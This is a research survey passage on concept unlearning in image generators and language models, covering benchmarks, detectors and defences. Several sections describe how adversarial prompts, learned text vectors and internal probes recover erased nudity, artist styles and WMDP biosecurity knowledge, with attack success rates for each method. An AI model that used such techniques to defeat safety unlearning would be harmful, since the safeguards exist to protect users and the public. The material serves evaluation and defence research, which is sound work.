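Most of the results so far come from experiments in which researchers unlearn a concept, generate images from a fixed list of prompts, and count how many images still show it. They then use other prompts to check how the unlearning affected the model's other outputs. Unlike adversarial prompts, these prompts are not written to defeat the unlearning.

### I2P and NudeNet

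For nudity, the prompts usually come from I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced along with Safe Latent Diffusion. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that I2P's 4,703 prompts come from Lexica, a website that stores generated images with their prompts. Schramowski and colleagues searched the site for 26 words and phrases associated with unsafe content. Each prompt has a seed, a number that fixes the random starting noise, so researchers can compare models using the same noise. In the ESD tests, Gandikota and colleagues generated one image per prompt.

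Few I2P prompts are explicit requests for unsafe content. When Chen and colleagues scored the wording with an automated tool, only 1.5 per cent of the prompts were clearly offensive. Human annotators found nudity in 15.5 per cent of the original model's images, violence in 10.1 per cent and horror in 20.7 per cent. I2P is therefore a reasonable test for nudity that users did not explicitly request. However, most of its prompts are of little use for judging whether a model has unlearned nudity, because the original model did not produce nudity from them either.

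The usual detector, NudeNet, detects individual body parts, and many papers report the total number of exposed parts. Gandikota and colleagues counted nine kinds, including feet, armpits and bellies. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), which tested an autoregressive generator, these three made up 711 of the original model's 1,042 detections. UCE reduced the total by 38 per cent, to 646, but the entire reduction came from feet, armpits and bellies. Detections of breasts, buttocks, genitals and anuses rose from 331 to 358.

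NudeNet also gives each detection a confidence score, and researchers choose how high the score must be to count. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6, while Kil and colleagues used 0.8 because lower thresholds gave too many false positives. *TEA* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 67.9 per cent of images from the original Flux model, while another detector, LlavaGuard, flagged only 11.5 per cent of the same images. After unlearning, some of the images that NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. *VisualErase* (2026) lists male torsos, blurred patches, armour and puppets among the causes of false positives.

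NudeNet can also miss nude images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that it missed between 43 and 50 per cent of them, although about 99 per cent of the images it flagged did contain nudity. The study counted only explicit body parts, which probably explains much of the difference from the studies that found many false alarms. These misses would distort the percentage reduction only if NudeNet missed a different share of nude images after unlearning than before. That could happen because unlearned models may produce more distorted or partly covered bodies, and the detector's error rate on these could be quite different.

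### FID and CLIP score

To measure damage, researchers usually generate images from thousands of captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and calculate two scores. For FID, a recognition network turns each generated and real image into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

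The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and a higher score means a better fit. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100.

Both scores are poor at detecting the loss of a single concept. A model that can no longer draw springer spaniels may keep almost the same FID, since very few captions mention them. The CLIP score is also unreliable for checking whether the target concept is gone. When Liu and colleagues scored images with and without nudity, the two sets of scores overlapped substantially.

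### Thirteen methods on the same prompts

Because papers differ in so many of these choices, Chen and colleagues ran 13 methods themselves, in what they describe as the first systematic study of unlearning for unsafe content. They applied every method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, first to unlearn nudity, violence and horror together, then each separately. They used I2P and three smaller sets of prompts. Their detector was a vision-language model rather than NudeNet, and it matched human labels better overall than the other detectors they tried.

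Their main measure is the percentage drop in the number of unsafe images. The table gives results for some of the methods. The FID is for the models that unlearned all three themes, and the nudity column is for models that unlearned only nudity.

| Method | Reduction, all three themes | Reduction in nudity on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 91.8% | 93.8% | 33.4 |
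| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 81.6% | 22.2 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 80.9% | 24.7 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 65.1% | 51.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 29.0% | 46.8% | 19.3 |
| UCE | 26.1% | 48.6% | 33.7 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 72.1% | 17.8 |

Safe Latent Diffusion did best overall, and AdvUnlearn was the most effective of the methods that change the weights. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, and this training took about ten hours on one GPU.

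ESD-u reduced nudity by 72.1 per cent when that was the only target, but almost failed when it had to unlearn everything at once. Chen and colleagues used each method's recommended general settings and suspect that ESD-u needs different ones for different concepts. So its low score is good evidence that the method is sensitive to its set-up, but not that it cannot do better.

SalUn reduced nudity on I2P by 24.8 per cent when trained on 20 images and by 97.1 per cent when trained on 1,000, while the FID rose from 17.9 to 23.7. It reduced exposed feet, armpits and bellies more than it reduced exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals. Chen and colleagues think training on unsafe images taught the model to associate the whole body with nudity.

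Horror was harder to unlearn than nudity or violence. It often depends on mood and context, with no single object for a method to target. After MACE was used to unlearn horror with 200 images, the model produced 14 per cent more horror images from I2P prompts than the original model did.

### Descriptions that avoid the concept's name

A prompt can describe a dog without using the word "dog". *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is a benchmark built around such prompts. It covers 206 concepts: everyday objects, celebrities, art styles, company logos and the seven categories of unsafe content in I2P. For each concept, ChatGPT wrote short and long descriptions that left out the concept's name, and the researchers generated 30 images per prompt.

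After everyday objects were unlearned with MACE, the target was absent from 98.6 per cent of images when the prompt named it, but from only 70.5 per cent when the prompt was a long description. The original model also drew the object less often from long descriptions (76.8 per cent of images) than from names (94.3 per cent). Relative to those rates, MACE prevented about 98 per cent of the object's appearances when the prompt used the name, but only about 62 per cent when it used a long description.

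The difference was larger for unsafe content. The original model showed the target in 52.9 per cent of images generated from names and 39.4 per cent of those generated from long descriptions. MACE lowered these figures to 18.6 and 34.5 per cent, so it had little effect on content that the prompt only described. ESD lowered the figure for descriptions somewhat further, to 29.3 per cent. The celebrity results are much weaker evidence about unlearning, because the original model rarely drew the right person from a long description.

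Wei and colleagues also compared how unlearning affects random and visually similar concepts. After MACE unlearned an object, a classifier recognised 91.6 per cent of images of random other objects but only 79.4 per cent of images of similar ones, compared with about 94 per cent on both for the original model. Motorbikes, for example, were hard to retain when the target was a bicycle. With ESD, recognition of similar objects fell to 74.6 per cent even though its FID improved from 42.9 to 34.8, which shows that FID can improve while related concepts are seriously damaged.

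The benchmark also tests whether unlearning changes the people a model draws by default. ESD made images from neutral prompts such as "a person" more similar to images of men. Wei and colleagues write that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but the ethnicity scores in their CLIP-based results stayed level or fell.

### Damage to related and accompanying concepts

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) examined how unlearning spreads through a hierarchy of concepts. The researchers combined 79 objects from 11 broad categories with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "an image of a small red wooden car". They tested six methods, with four images per prompt.

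The methods often removed the target concept only partly and also damaged other concepts. The original model drew the target and its variants in about 92 per cent of images. Unlearning lowered this to between 23 and 34 per cent, according to a CLIP classifier. But the success rate on concepts that the model should have retained also fell, from 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent. For example, after the researchers unlearned "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

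Unlearning a broad category hardly affected images of its members. With "vehicle" as the target, the models still produced vehicles in 92 to 95 per cent of images from prompts for cars, buses and other specific kinds, compared with 96 per cent for the original model. This is a serious problem if a developer expects one general word to cover every specific kind. The result is less surprising for methods that train on a single keyword, and a developer could also list the specific kinds. Unlearning them one at a time worked better than unlearning them all at once.

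Some of the damage appears only in scenes with several objects. When a prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model that had unlearned couches could turn the plant blue instead. The share of images with this kind of error rose from 35 per cent in the original model to between 52 and 61 per cent after unlearning. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) examines how models lose the ability to combine objects and their attributes correctly after unlearning nudity. It controls for random variation between images, so differences in the objects and their arrangement reflect the unlearning.

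Unlearning can also damage harmless concepts that usually appear alongside the target. The main example in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is "person", which almost always accompanies nudity. Several models that had unlearned nudity often failed to draw a person even from the prompt "A person". The methods used on these models included Adaptive Guided Erasure, which had protected related object classes well in tests by Bui and colleagues. Similarly, unlearning Van Gogh made stars harder to generate, and unlearning the tench, a freshwater fish, made fresh water harder to generate.

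To measure the problem, Kim and colleagues generate images from prompts for the accompanying concept. CLIP compares each image with the word for that concept and 80 unrelated object names, and the image passes only if the concept's word is the closest match. Across methods and targets, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.905 with human counts, though it was lower than the human count for one method that generated barely recognisable people.

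This matters especially for nudity tests, because a model that no longer draws people will score very well on NudeNet, a nudity detector. A low number of detections is convincing only if the researchers also check that the images still show the legitimate content described in the prompt.

### The same prompt with different starting noise

I2P gives each prompt a fixed seed, which makes comparisons fairer but tests only one of the many images the prompt can produce. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated one image from each of 200 prompts for nudity using the benchmark's seed, then 20 more from each prompt using different seeds.

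With one seed per prompt, 28 of ESD's first 200 images contained nudity (14.0 per cent). With 20 seeds, 510 of 4,000 did (12.8 per cent). The single seed therefore gave a good estimate of the average failure rate, but it was a poor guide to which prompts were safe. Among prompts that had passed the first test, 7 per cent of the new images contained nudity with ESD, 22 per cent with MACE and 25 per cent with UCE. The rate was highest with Forget-Me-Not, at 55 per cent, but that method had barely unlearned nudity and had failed on 152 of the first 200 images.

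ESD's failures were also unevenly spread. Its figures imply that about 240 came from the 172 prompts that had passed, and the other 270 from 28 prompts that failed about half the time.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to training. Only some starting noises lead to the concept, so when a method samples noise at random, many of its few training steps have little effect. More steps would risk damaging other content. The researchers generate images from 20 noise samples, use a classifier to pick the four that still show the concept most clearly, and train on those. This reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 201 and those of another method, ACE, from 491 to 60. ACE's FID rose slightly, from 18.5 to 19.0.

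### Small failure rates over many images

If each image has a probability $p$ of showing the target, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent images is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The improved version of ACE had the lowest failure rate in the study, at 60 in 4,000, or 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one image with nudity is 26 per cent after 20 images and 78 per cent after 100. A service that received a million similar prompts would produce about 15,000 such images. Most users do not ask for nudity, so the rate across all requests would be lower. But failures cluster on certain prompts, and someone who wants nudity can reuse a prompt that has produced it.

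A model with a perfect score, meaning no nudity detected in 4,703 independent images, can still fail. The 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/4{,}703$, or 0.06 per cent. That allows about 640 failures per million images from similar prompts, or roughly twice as many if the detector misses half of them.

Unlearning has not removed the concept of a dog if the model still draws one from a description that never uses the word "dog". If the model draws no dogs, researchers can conclude only that the concept is suppressed for the prompts and starting noises they tried.

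## Evidence from adversarial prompts

Tests with ordinary prompts estimate how often a model fails in normal use. An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to make an unlearned model produce the concept it was meant to forget, so it tests whether a determined person could still obtain that concept. By 2024, several research groups had used automated searches to find inputs that made early unlearned models produce such concepts again. Papers that propose defences usually report the share of attempts in which such a search succeeds, called the success rate.

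The result depends on what the tester can access. A customer of an online service can only type prompts and look at the pictures. Someone who holds a model's weights can use its internal calculations to guide a search for prompts, and can supply text vectors that don't correspond to any words. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested a model that had unlearned nudity through UCE. Prompts prepared without access to the model succeeded 33.1 per cent of the time, while two searches that used the weights succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

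### Why other routes stay open

Other inputs can still produce a picture after its usual word has been edited. In the earlier two-dimensional example of UCE, the edit mapped the target $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. But the edited matrix still maps another vector, $(-0.33,1.33)$, to $(1,0)$, which was the target's original output. The later layers then receive the same signal as before the edit, so they should respond the same way.

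Related words can also keep their effect after unlearning. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ESD to unlearn the word "nudity" and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed. Predictions for the word and a near synonym changed considerably, but those for three more distantly related words changed little. Adding synonyms to the training list is not enough either. When *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) unlearned churches this way, ordinary prompts no longer produced them, but a text vector found by optimisation still did.

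### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, borrowed adversarial training from image classification. Their method, AdvUnlearn, first searches for a prompt $c^*$ that brings the concept back from the current model. It then changes the weights to reduce

$$L=L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_r\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r,t)\rVert^2$$

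and searches again. The first term is ESD's loss on the prompt it has just found. The second is the usual retention term, calculated on 243 prompts from which a language model has filtered out anything related to the target.

The researchers built the method up in stages, testing each version on nudity with a search that used the weights but was limited to text:

| Version | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
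| Original model | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Adversarial training of the denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same, with the retention term | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Adversarial training of the text encoder, with the retention term | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the denoiser, the retention term restored most of the image quality but lost over two-thirds of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better compromise. The retention term was essential there, because applying plain ESD to the text encoder lowered the attack success rate to 3.52 per cent but raised the FID to 59.10. AdvUnlearn's images also matched ordinary captions less well, with a CLIP score of 0.290 compared with 0.311 for the original model.

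Learned vectors recovered removed concepts more often than text prompts did. They recovered nudity in 39.44 per cent of attempts and Van Gogh's style in 28 per cent, while text prompts recovered that style in 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger space that continuous vectors offer. They also moved the trained encoder into other image generators without further training, and nudity became harder to recover there too. But as with HiRM, anyone who has the weights can put the original encoder back.

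### RECE

Gong and colleagues wanted similar protection without long training. Their method, RECE, starts with a UCE edit. It then calculates the text vector that makes the edited matrices produce the output closest to what the original matrices produced for the target's name, and applies another UCE edit to that vector. For nudity, it does this three times. By the fourth round, the calculated vector no longer produced nudity, so further edits would have damaged the model for little benefit.

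Editing these vectors directly made pictures of unrelated subjects much worse. RECE therefore penalizes longer vectors. A zero vector would leave the matrix unchanged, so shorter vectors should disturb other concepts less.

RECE takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE. On the I2P prompts, it left 66 nudity detections, compared with 186 for UCE and 646 for the original model. Its FID relative to the original model's images was 2.82, slightly worse than UCE's 1.82. Adversarial prompts prepared without access to the model succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time, but the two searches that used the weights succeeded about 65 per cent of the time.

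RECE was also less effective on male nudity. Detections of female nudity fell from 204 to 8 and those of male nudity from 56 to 10. Stable Diffusion generates almost only women when prompted with "nudity", and the vectors that RECE calculates from this word have the same bias.

### STEREO

Repeated adversarial training can damage a model because the changes from each round accumulate. STEREO uses these rounds only to collect adversarial inputs, then discards the damaged model.

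In its first stage, STEREO alternates between unlearning the concept and searching for a text vector that brings it back. The second stage returns to the original model and unlearns the concept once, using the collected vectors. Apart from a rescaling of some terms, the training target is

$$y=u+s\left[(v_a-u)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(v_i-u)\right]$$

where $u$ is the original model's prediction without a prompt, $v_i$ its prediction with the $i$-th collected input, and $s$ the strength. The remaining term, $v_a$, is its prediction with an anchor prompt that puts the target in an ordinary setting. With the anchor "parachute in the sky", the parachute largely cancels out and the sky remains.

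After the first stage alone, learned vectors still recovered nudity 54.7 per cent of the time, and the model's FID was 50.32. The full method lowered these figures to 4.2 per cent and 15.70, compared with an FID of 14.13 for the original model. When Srivatsan and colleagues used ESD's loss in the second stage instead, the figures were 35.8 per cent and 38.06. The improvement therefore comes from the new training target as well as from the collected inputs.

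In the same tests, learned vectors succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time against RECE and 66.3 per cent against AdvUnlearn. *SuMa* (2025) likewise found that AdvUnlearn was vulnerable to learned vectors, and that STEREO resisted them but lost image quality. However, STEREO's training uses the same general kind of search as this test, so the test is only partly independent of the training.

### AEGIS

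ESD trains the model to move away from the original model's prediction for a single word, which may be far from the centre of the wider concept. AEGIS replaces the word with a vector that it keeps adjusting to stay close to how both the original and the current model represent the concept. The formula for the training target is otherwise the same. AEGIS also trains the model to predict this target for adversarial prompts. Using the adjusted vector alone in ESD lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 76.1 to 26.1 per cent.

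AEGIS protects other concepts without using retention data. It keeps the weights near their original values. When an unlearning step would move them further in the direction they have already moved, AEGIS removes some or all of the movement in that direction. For example, if the weights have already moved by $(2,0)$ and the next step would add $(3,4)$, a full-strength correction reduces the step to $(0,4)$, and a half-strength correction reduces it to $(1.5,4)$. AEGIS starts with a weak correction so that unlearning can begin, then strengthens it later.

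For nudity, three text-based tests succeeded between 3.5 and 12.1 per cent of the time, and the FID rose from 16.70 to 17.43. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rates were between 12.7 and 35.9 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data make its concepts harder to separate. Their proofs concern the training procedure and do not establish which inputs the finished model will resist.

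### VisualErase

*VisualErase* starts from pictures, whereas the earlier defences all start from text, and it changes the path from a noisy image to a clean one. Like DUO, it uses pairs of pictures that differ mainly in the target concept. To make these pairs, an image editor turns a Van Gogh into a realistic scene, replaces a celebrity's face with an invented one, or adds clothes to a nude figure.

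VisualErase adds noise to the latent of the original picture, which gives $z_t$, and calculates the noise prediction that would lead to the edited picture's latent, $z_{\text{edit}}$:

$$y=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_{\text{edit}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Suppose one number in the latent is 1 for the original picture and 0.4 for the edited one. With $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}=0.8$, $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}=0.6$ and a noise value of 0.5, the noisy number is $0.8+0.3=1.1$. An ordinary denoiser should predict 0.5, but the new target is $(1.1-0.32)/0.6=1.3$. Removing that much noise gives 0.4, as in the edited picture.

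The model learns the same target with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt, so the change does not depend on the caption. A retention term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model. Training needs no adversarial prompts, but someone has to make the pairs. Unlearning Van Gogh's style used 1,000 pairs made from 100 pictures, and unlearning nudity used 109 pairs. After unlearning nudity, the model sometimes drew a blurred patch where clothes should have been.

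### Robustness and image quality compared

Li and colleagues tested several defences on Van Gogh's style, as did *VisualErase*. The first two columns of results in the table come from Li and colleagues, who used three text-based tests. The other columns come from *VisualErase*, which used five text-based tests and one with learned vectors. The text columns show the result of the most successful test in each case.

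| Method | Text (3 tests) | FID | Text (5 tests) | Learned vectors | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 16.70 | 96% | 60% | 14.0 |
| RECE | 84% | 17.59 | 64% | 40% | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 58% | 19.42 | 2% | 44% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 48% | 20.42 | 0% | 4% | 15.8 |
| AEGIS | 36% | 17.25 | – | – | – |
| VisualErase | – | – | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

The figures for AdvUnlearn differ between the two sets of tests partly because Li and colleagues tested the weaker version, which trains the denoiser. There is no similar explanation for STEREO, whose highest text result is 48 per cent in one set and zero in the other. Comparisons are therefore more reliable within a set than between sets, and readers cannot use the table to rank AEGIS against VisualErase.

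Within each set, the newest method has the lowest attack success rates and loses less image quality than STEREO. These results are encouraging, but they come from the methods' own developers. A small rise in FID also does not show that the model can still draw other painters' styles. Resistance to text prompts does not prove that the style is gone from the model either, since a probe that uses no text still recovered it from the older defences.

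### Altered prompts in language models

Changing the prompt can also recover knowledge from unlearned language models. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions. With one kind of altered prompt, a model unlearned with ELM rose from about 30 per cent correct to 57.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the original model. The other seven methods showed no comparable recovery, but four of them also lowered the models' general ability, which may partly explain their resistance.

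A conversation can be a harder test of unlearning than a single question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many methods failed when the prompt included earlier dialogue or a request for the model to correct itself. Stronger unlearning helped but made the responses worse, a tradeoff similar to the one in image generators. The study tested only two models and used only multiple-choice questions.

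Other studies found smaller effects. In *ReLearn* (2025), an adversarial prompt reduced the forgetting score of gradient ascent by 5.0 per cent and that of NPO by 9.1 per cent. The method in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) kept WMDP scores stable in three other languages and allowed only limited recovery with adversarial prompts. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, reports almost no recovery on TOFU's paraphrased questions. Unlearning in language models can therefore still work when the wording changes, but success on the original questions is weak evidence that it will.

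### Why passing known tests is no guarantee

In both fields, researchers test a finite set of inputs. If $p(c)$ is the chance that input $c$ produces the target, $T$ is the set of tested inputs and $C$ is the set of all possible inputs, then

$$\max_{c\in T}p(c)\;\leq\;\max_{c\in C}p(c)$$

A test can show that a model is vulnerable, but failing to find a successful attack puts no upper limit on the worst case. Statistical limits for ordinary prompts don't help here, because they assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and an adversary will look for prompts that don't.

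Text is discrete, so the number of prompts of a given length is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. An image generator turns the prompt into continuous vectors and then follows a continuous path from noise to picture, so a tester with the model's weights can vary both in more ways than could ever be listed. Language models also use continuous vectors internally, so this contrast is strongest for testers who can only type prompts.

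In the Van Gogh tests of AdvUnlearn, no text-based search succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time, but learned vectors recovered the style in 44 per cent of attempts. Testing with text-based searches alone could therefore have suggested that the style was gone. VisualErase resisted both kinds of attack without having trained on either, which is stronger evidence than resisting attacks it had trained on. But its results date only from October 2026, and a search designed against it could still find a weakness that the existing tests missed.

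## Evidence from inside the model

Prompt tests change only the text given to a model. Someone with access to the weights can also intervene while the model is generating a picture, or examine its internal activity directly. Researchers call such tests probes. A probe can bring out a concept that no known prompt produces, so it should be better at distinguishing removal from suppression. But the probe can also add information of its own, which makes a recovered concept harder to interpret.

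### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind MACE) describes two things unlearning might do. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it, but could still draw it if something else led it there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt may still steer the model towards the concept, but the concept has become so unlikely that the model draws something similar instead.

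These mechanisms correspond roughly to suppression and removal. However, Lu and colleagues inferred the mechanisms from how a model behaves under several tests, and they found that some methods show signs of both.

They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. Some of them had helped develop ESD, UCE and the task-vector method, so they were partly testing their own work.

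### Four kinds of probe

One kind of probe searches for an input that still makes the model produce the concept. Lu and colleagues used adversarial text and learned vectors, as the tests of AdvUnlearn and STEREO did.

Another test gives the unlearned model visual context to see whether it can continue an existing picture of the concept. In one version, the unlearned model fills a hole in a finished picture. In the other, the original model carries out the first 10% or 20% of the denoising steps and the unlearned model does the rest.

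A third kind adds extra noise during generation, which tests whether the concept is close to the path the model normally takes from noise to picture. It needs no special input or example picture. The researchers made 24 versions of each image and kept the one CLIP rated closest to the target, so the result doesn't measure how often a single image would show the concept.

Finally, they traced what the model drew in place of the target as unlearning became stronger.

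The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target in three of these tests. In the column for started pictures, the original model did the first fifth of the steps. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts the model should have kept.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned vectors | Started pictures | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
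| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. But with a learned vector, the UCE model drew the unlearned concept almost as reliably as it drew concepts nobody had tried to unlearn. UCE changes only how cross-attention handles the prompt, so it is not surprising that the rest of the model can still draw that concept.

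Gradient ascent resisted every probe in the table, but its model drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2 per cent of the time. General damage may therefore explain some of its resistance, but not all of it, because the model drew the target correctly far less often, only 0.6 per cent of the time.

STEREO resisted learned vectors about as well as the task-vector method did, but was much worse at resisting pictures that the original model had started. The STEREO model finished the picture with the concept 3.2 per cent of the time when the original model did the first tenth of the steps, and 21.2 per cent of the time when the original did the first fifth. STEREO trains against vectors that enter through the prompt, so it may offer less protection when the concept enters through the picture.

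The hole-filling results are harder to interpret because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the parts that already showed the target. It recognised the target in 61.7 to 69.1 per cent of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7 per cent for the original model. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more informative. They fell from 29.5 for the original model to 22.7 for STEREO but only to 25.9 for task vectors, and the task-vector model could still fill in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

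Lu and colleagues traced what replaced the erased concepts and found that gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent alternative, while ESD produced more varied images. They interpret a consistent alternative as a sign that the concept was destroyed, but acknowledge that avoidance can also produce one. Concept Ablation, which they did not test, is an obvious example, since the developer chooses the substitute.

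The mathematical argument for the noise probe is also weaker than it may look, because it rests on the assumption that the model has kept a trace of the concept. Given that assumption, extra noise gives the model some chance of producing the concept, which can explain a recovery but doesn't establish that the trace exists.

The study provides limited evidence about unlearning unsafe content because none of its 13 concepts was nudity or violence. The researchers also trained ESD for only 200 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original ESD experiments, so they may have tested a weaker version of it.

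### SAE-Audit

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked deeper inside the model using a test called SAE-Audit. They compared the original model's internal activity for pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder to split this activity into features, then selected a few dozen that responded to the target in the original model but much less after unlearning. They added a fixed combination of those features to the unlearned model's activity while it generated new scenes. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

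Shi and colleagues applied this to six methods and 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough scenes in which the original model showed the target and the unlearned model did not. A combination counted as recovered if the chosen features restored the target in a share of pictures at least 20 percentage points higher than the random features did, and a statistical test also favoured the chosen features.

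| Type of concept | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 of 28 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 |

For nudity, the chosen features restored the concept in 48 to 77 per cent of test pictures, depending on the unlearning method, while random features did so in at most 6 per cent. Among objects, recovery failed in two cases, cats and fire hydrants unlearned with ESD-u, which is the only one of the six methods that leaves cross-attention unchanged. Recovery was therefore most consistent after edits to cross-attention, which fits Lu and colleagues' results for UCE and ESD-x.

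All five successful recoveries were of Seurat's style. Other probes recovered some of the other painters' styles, so the failures with those painters do not show that their styles were gone. A direction averaged over all the internal activity, instead of a few features, met the 20-point margin in 9 of 14 combinations involving Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. A learned vector brought back Van Gogh's style in every test picture from an ESD-x model where SAE-Audit had failed to recover it.

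The recovery counts are also somewhat generous. Shi and colleagues used two methods to choose where in the model to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 combinations separately, and the table counts a combination if either method succeeded. They made some choices after seeing test results, and describe this part of the study as exploratory. The detectors also sometimes responded to fragments or textures, for example when bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the person the prompt had asked for.

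They therefore ran a fresh test on one combination, cats unlearned with UCE, with every choice fixed in advance. The chosen features restored a cat in 7 of 48 pictures and the random ones in none. The difference is real but falls short of the 20-point margin, and the original model passed the detector in only 21 of the 48. In a separate sample, human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the chosen features and 2 of 20 with random ones. A small trial on Flux gave a much weaker result, with 11 of 48 pictures against 8.

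### Whether the probe supplies the concept

The added features come from the original model, which knows the target. If $h$ is the unlearned model's own activity and $v$ is the direction that the probe adds, the later parts of the model receive

$$h'=h+v$$

Because $v$ contains information about cats, $h'$ does too, even if $h$ contains none. Recovering an image of a cat may therefore show only that the unlearned model can use such information, not that it kept any.

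The random features do not rule out this objection, because a direction that carries information about cats should beat a random one whether or not the model has kept anything about cats. The random features show only that an arbitrary disturbance of the same kind is not enough. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their probe carries information from the original model and that they have not resolved how much is left after unlearning.

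One of their own experiments shows how much the direction contributes. They applied an early version of the cat direction to an ESD-x model while it drew dogs from prompts that didn't mention cats. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the intervention and 3 of 40 with random features. In pictures of trucks, which have less in common with cats, the detector found cats in 5 of 40.

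However, the direction cannot contain a whole picture, because it is the same at every position in the image. The unlearned model has to determine where the ears and legs go. In some failures the picture contained fur but no cat, perhaps because the direction supplied the texture and the model did not supply the rest. When a recognisable cat does appear, the model must still contain much of the information needed to draw one. That information may be retained knowledge of cats, or knowledge of dogs and other animals that the model adapts.

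Applying the same probe to a model that never learned the target would separate these explanations. If the probe produces cats from that model too, recovering cats from an unlearned model is poor evidence that it kept the concept. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran this control on an image generator.

Researchers have tried something similar with image classifiers, and the results support the objection. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took classifiers that had unlearned a class and restored features from the original model. (This is a different group from the one that tested altered prompts on language models.) They also tested a classifier retrained on pictures of everything except birds. It recognised no birds on its own, but after they restored the features, its accuracy on birds was between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the layer.

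Jang and colleagues attribute this to general visual features learned in pretraining on a much larger collection of pictures. They did not repeat that pretraining. Their explanation is plausible, since the collection very probably included birds. But the retraining never taught the classifier to give "bird" as an answer, so the restored features must account for much of the result. One method that resets some layers stayed at zero, so supplying features does not always work. That result is ambiguous, though, because the reset layers may be unable to use features from the original model.

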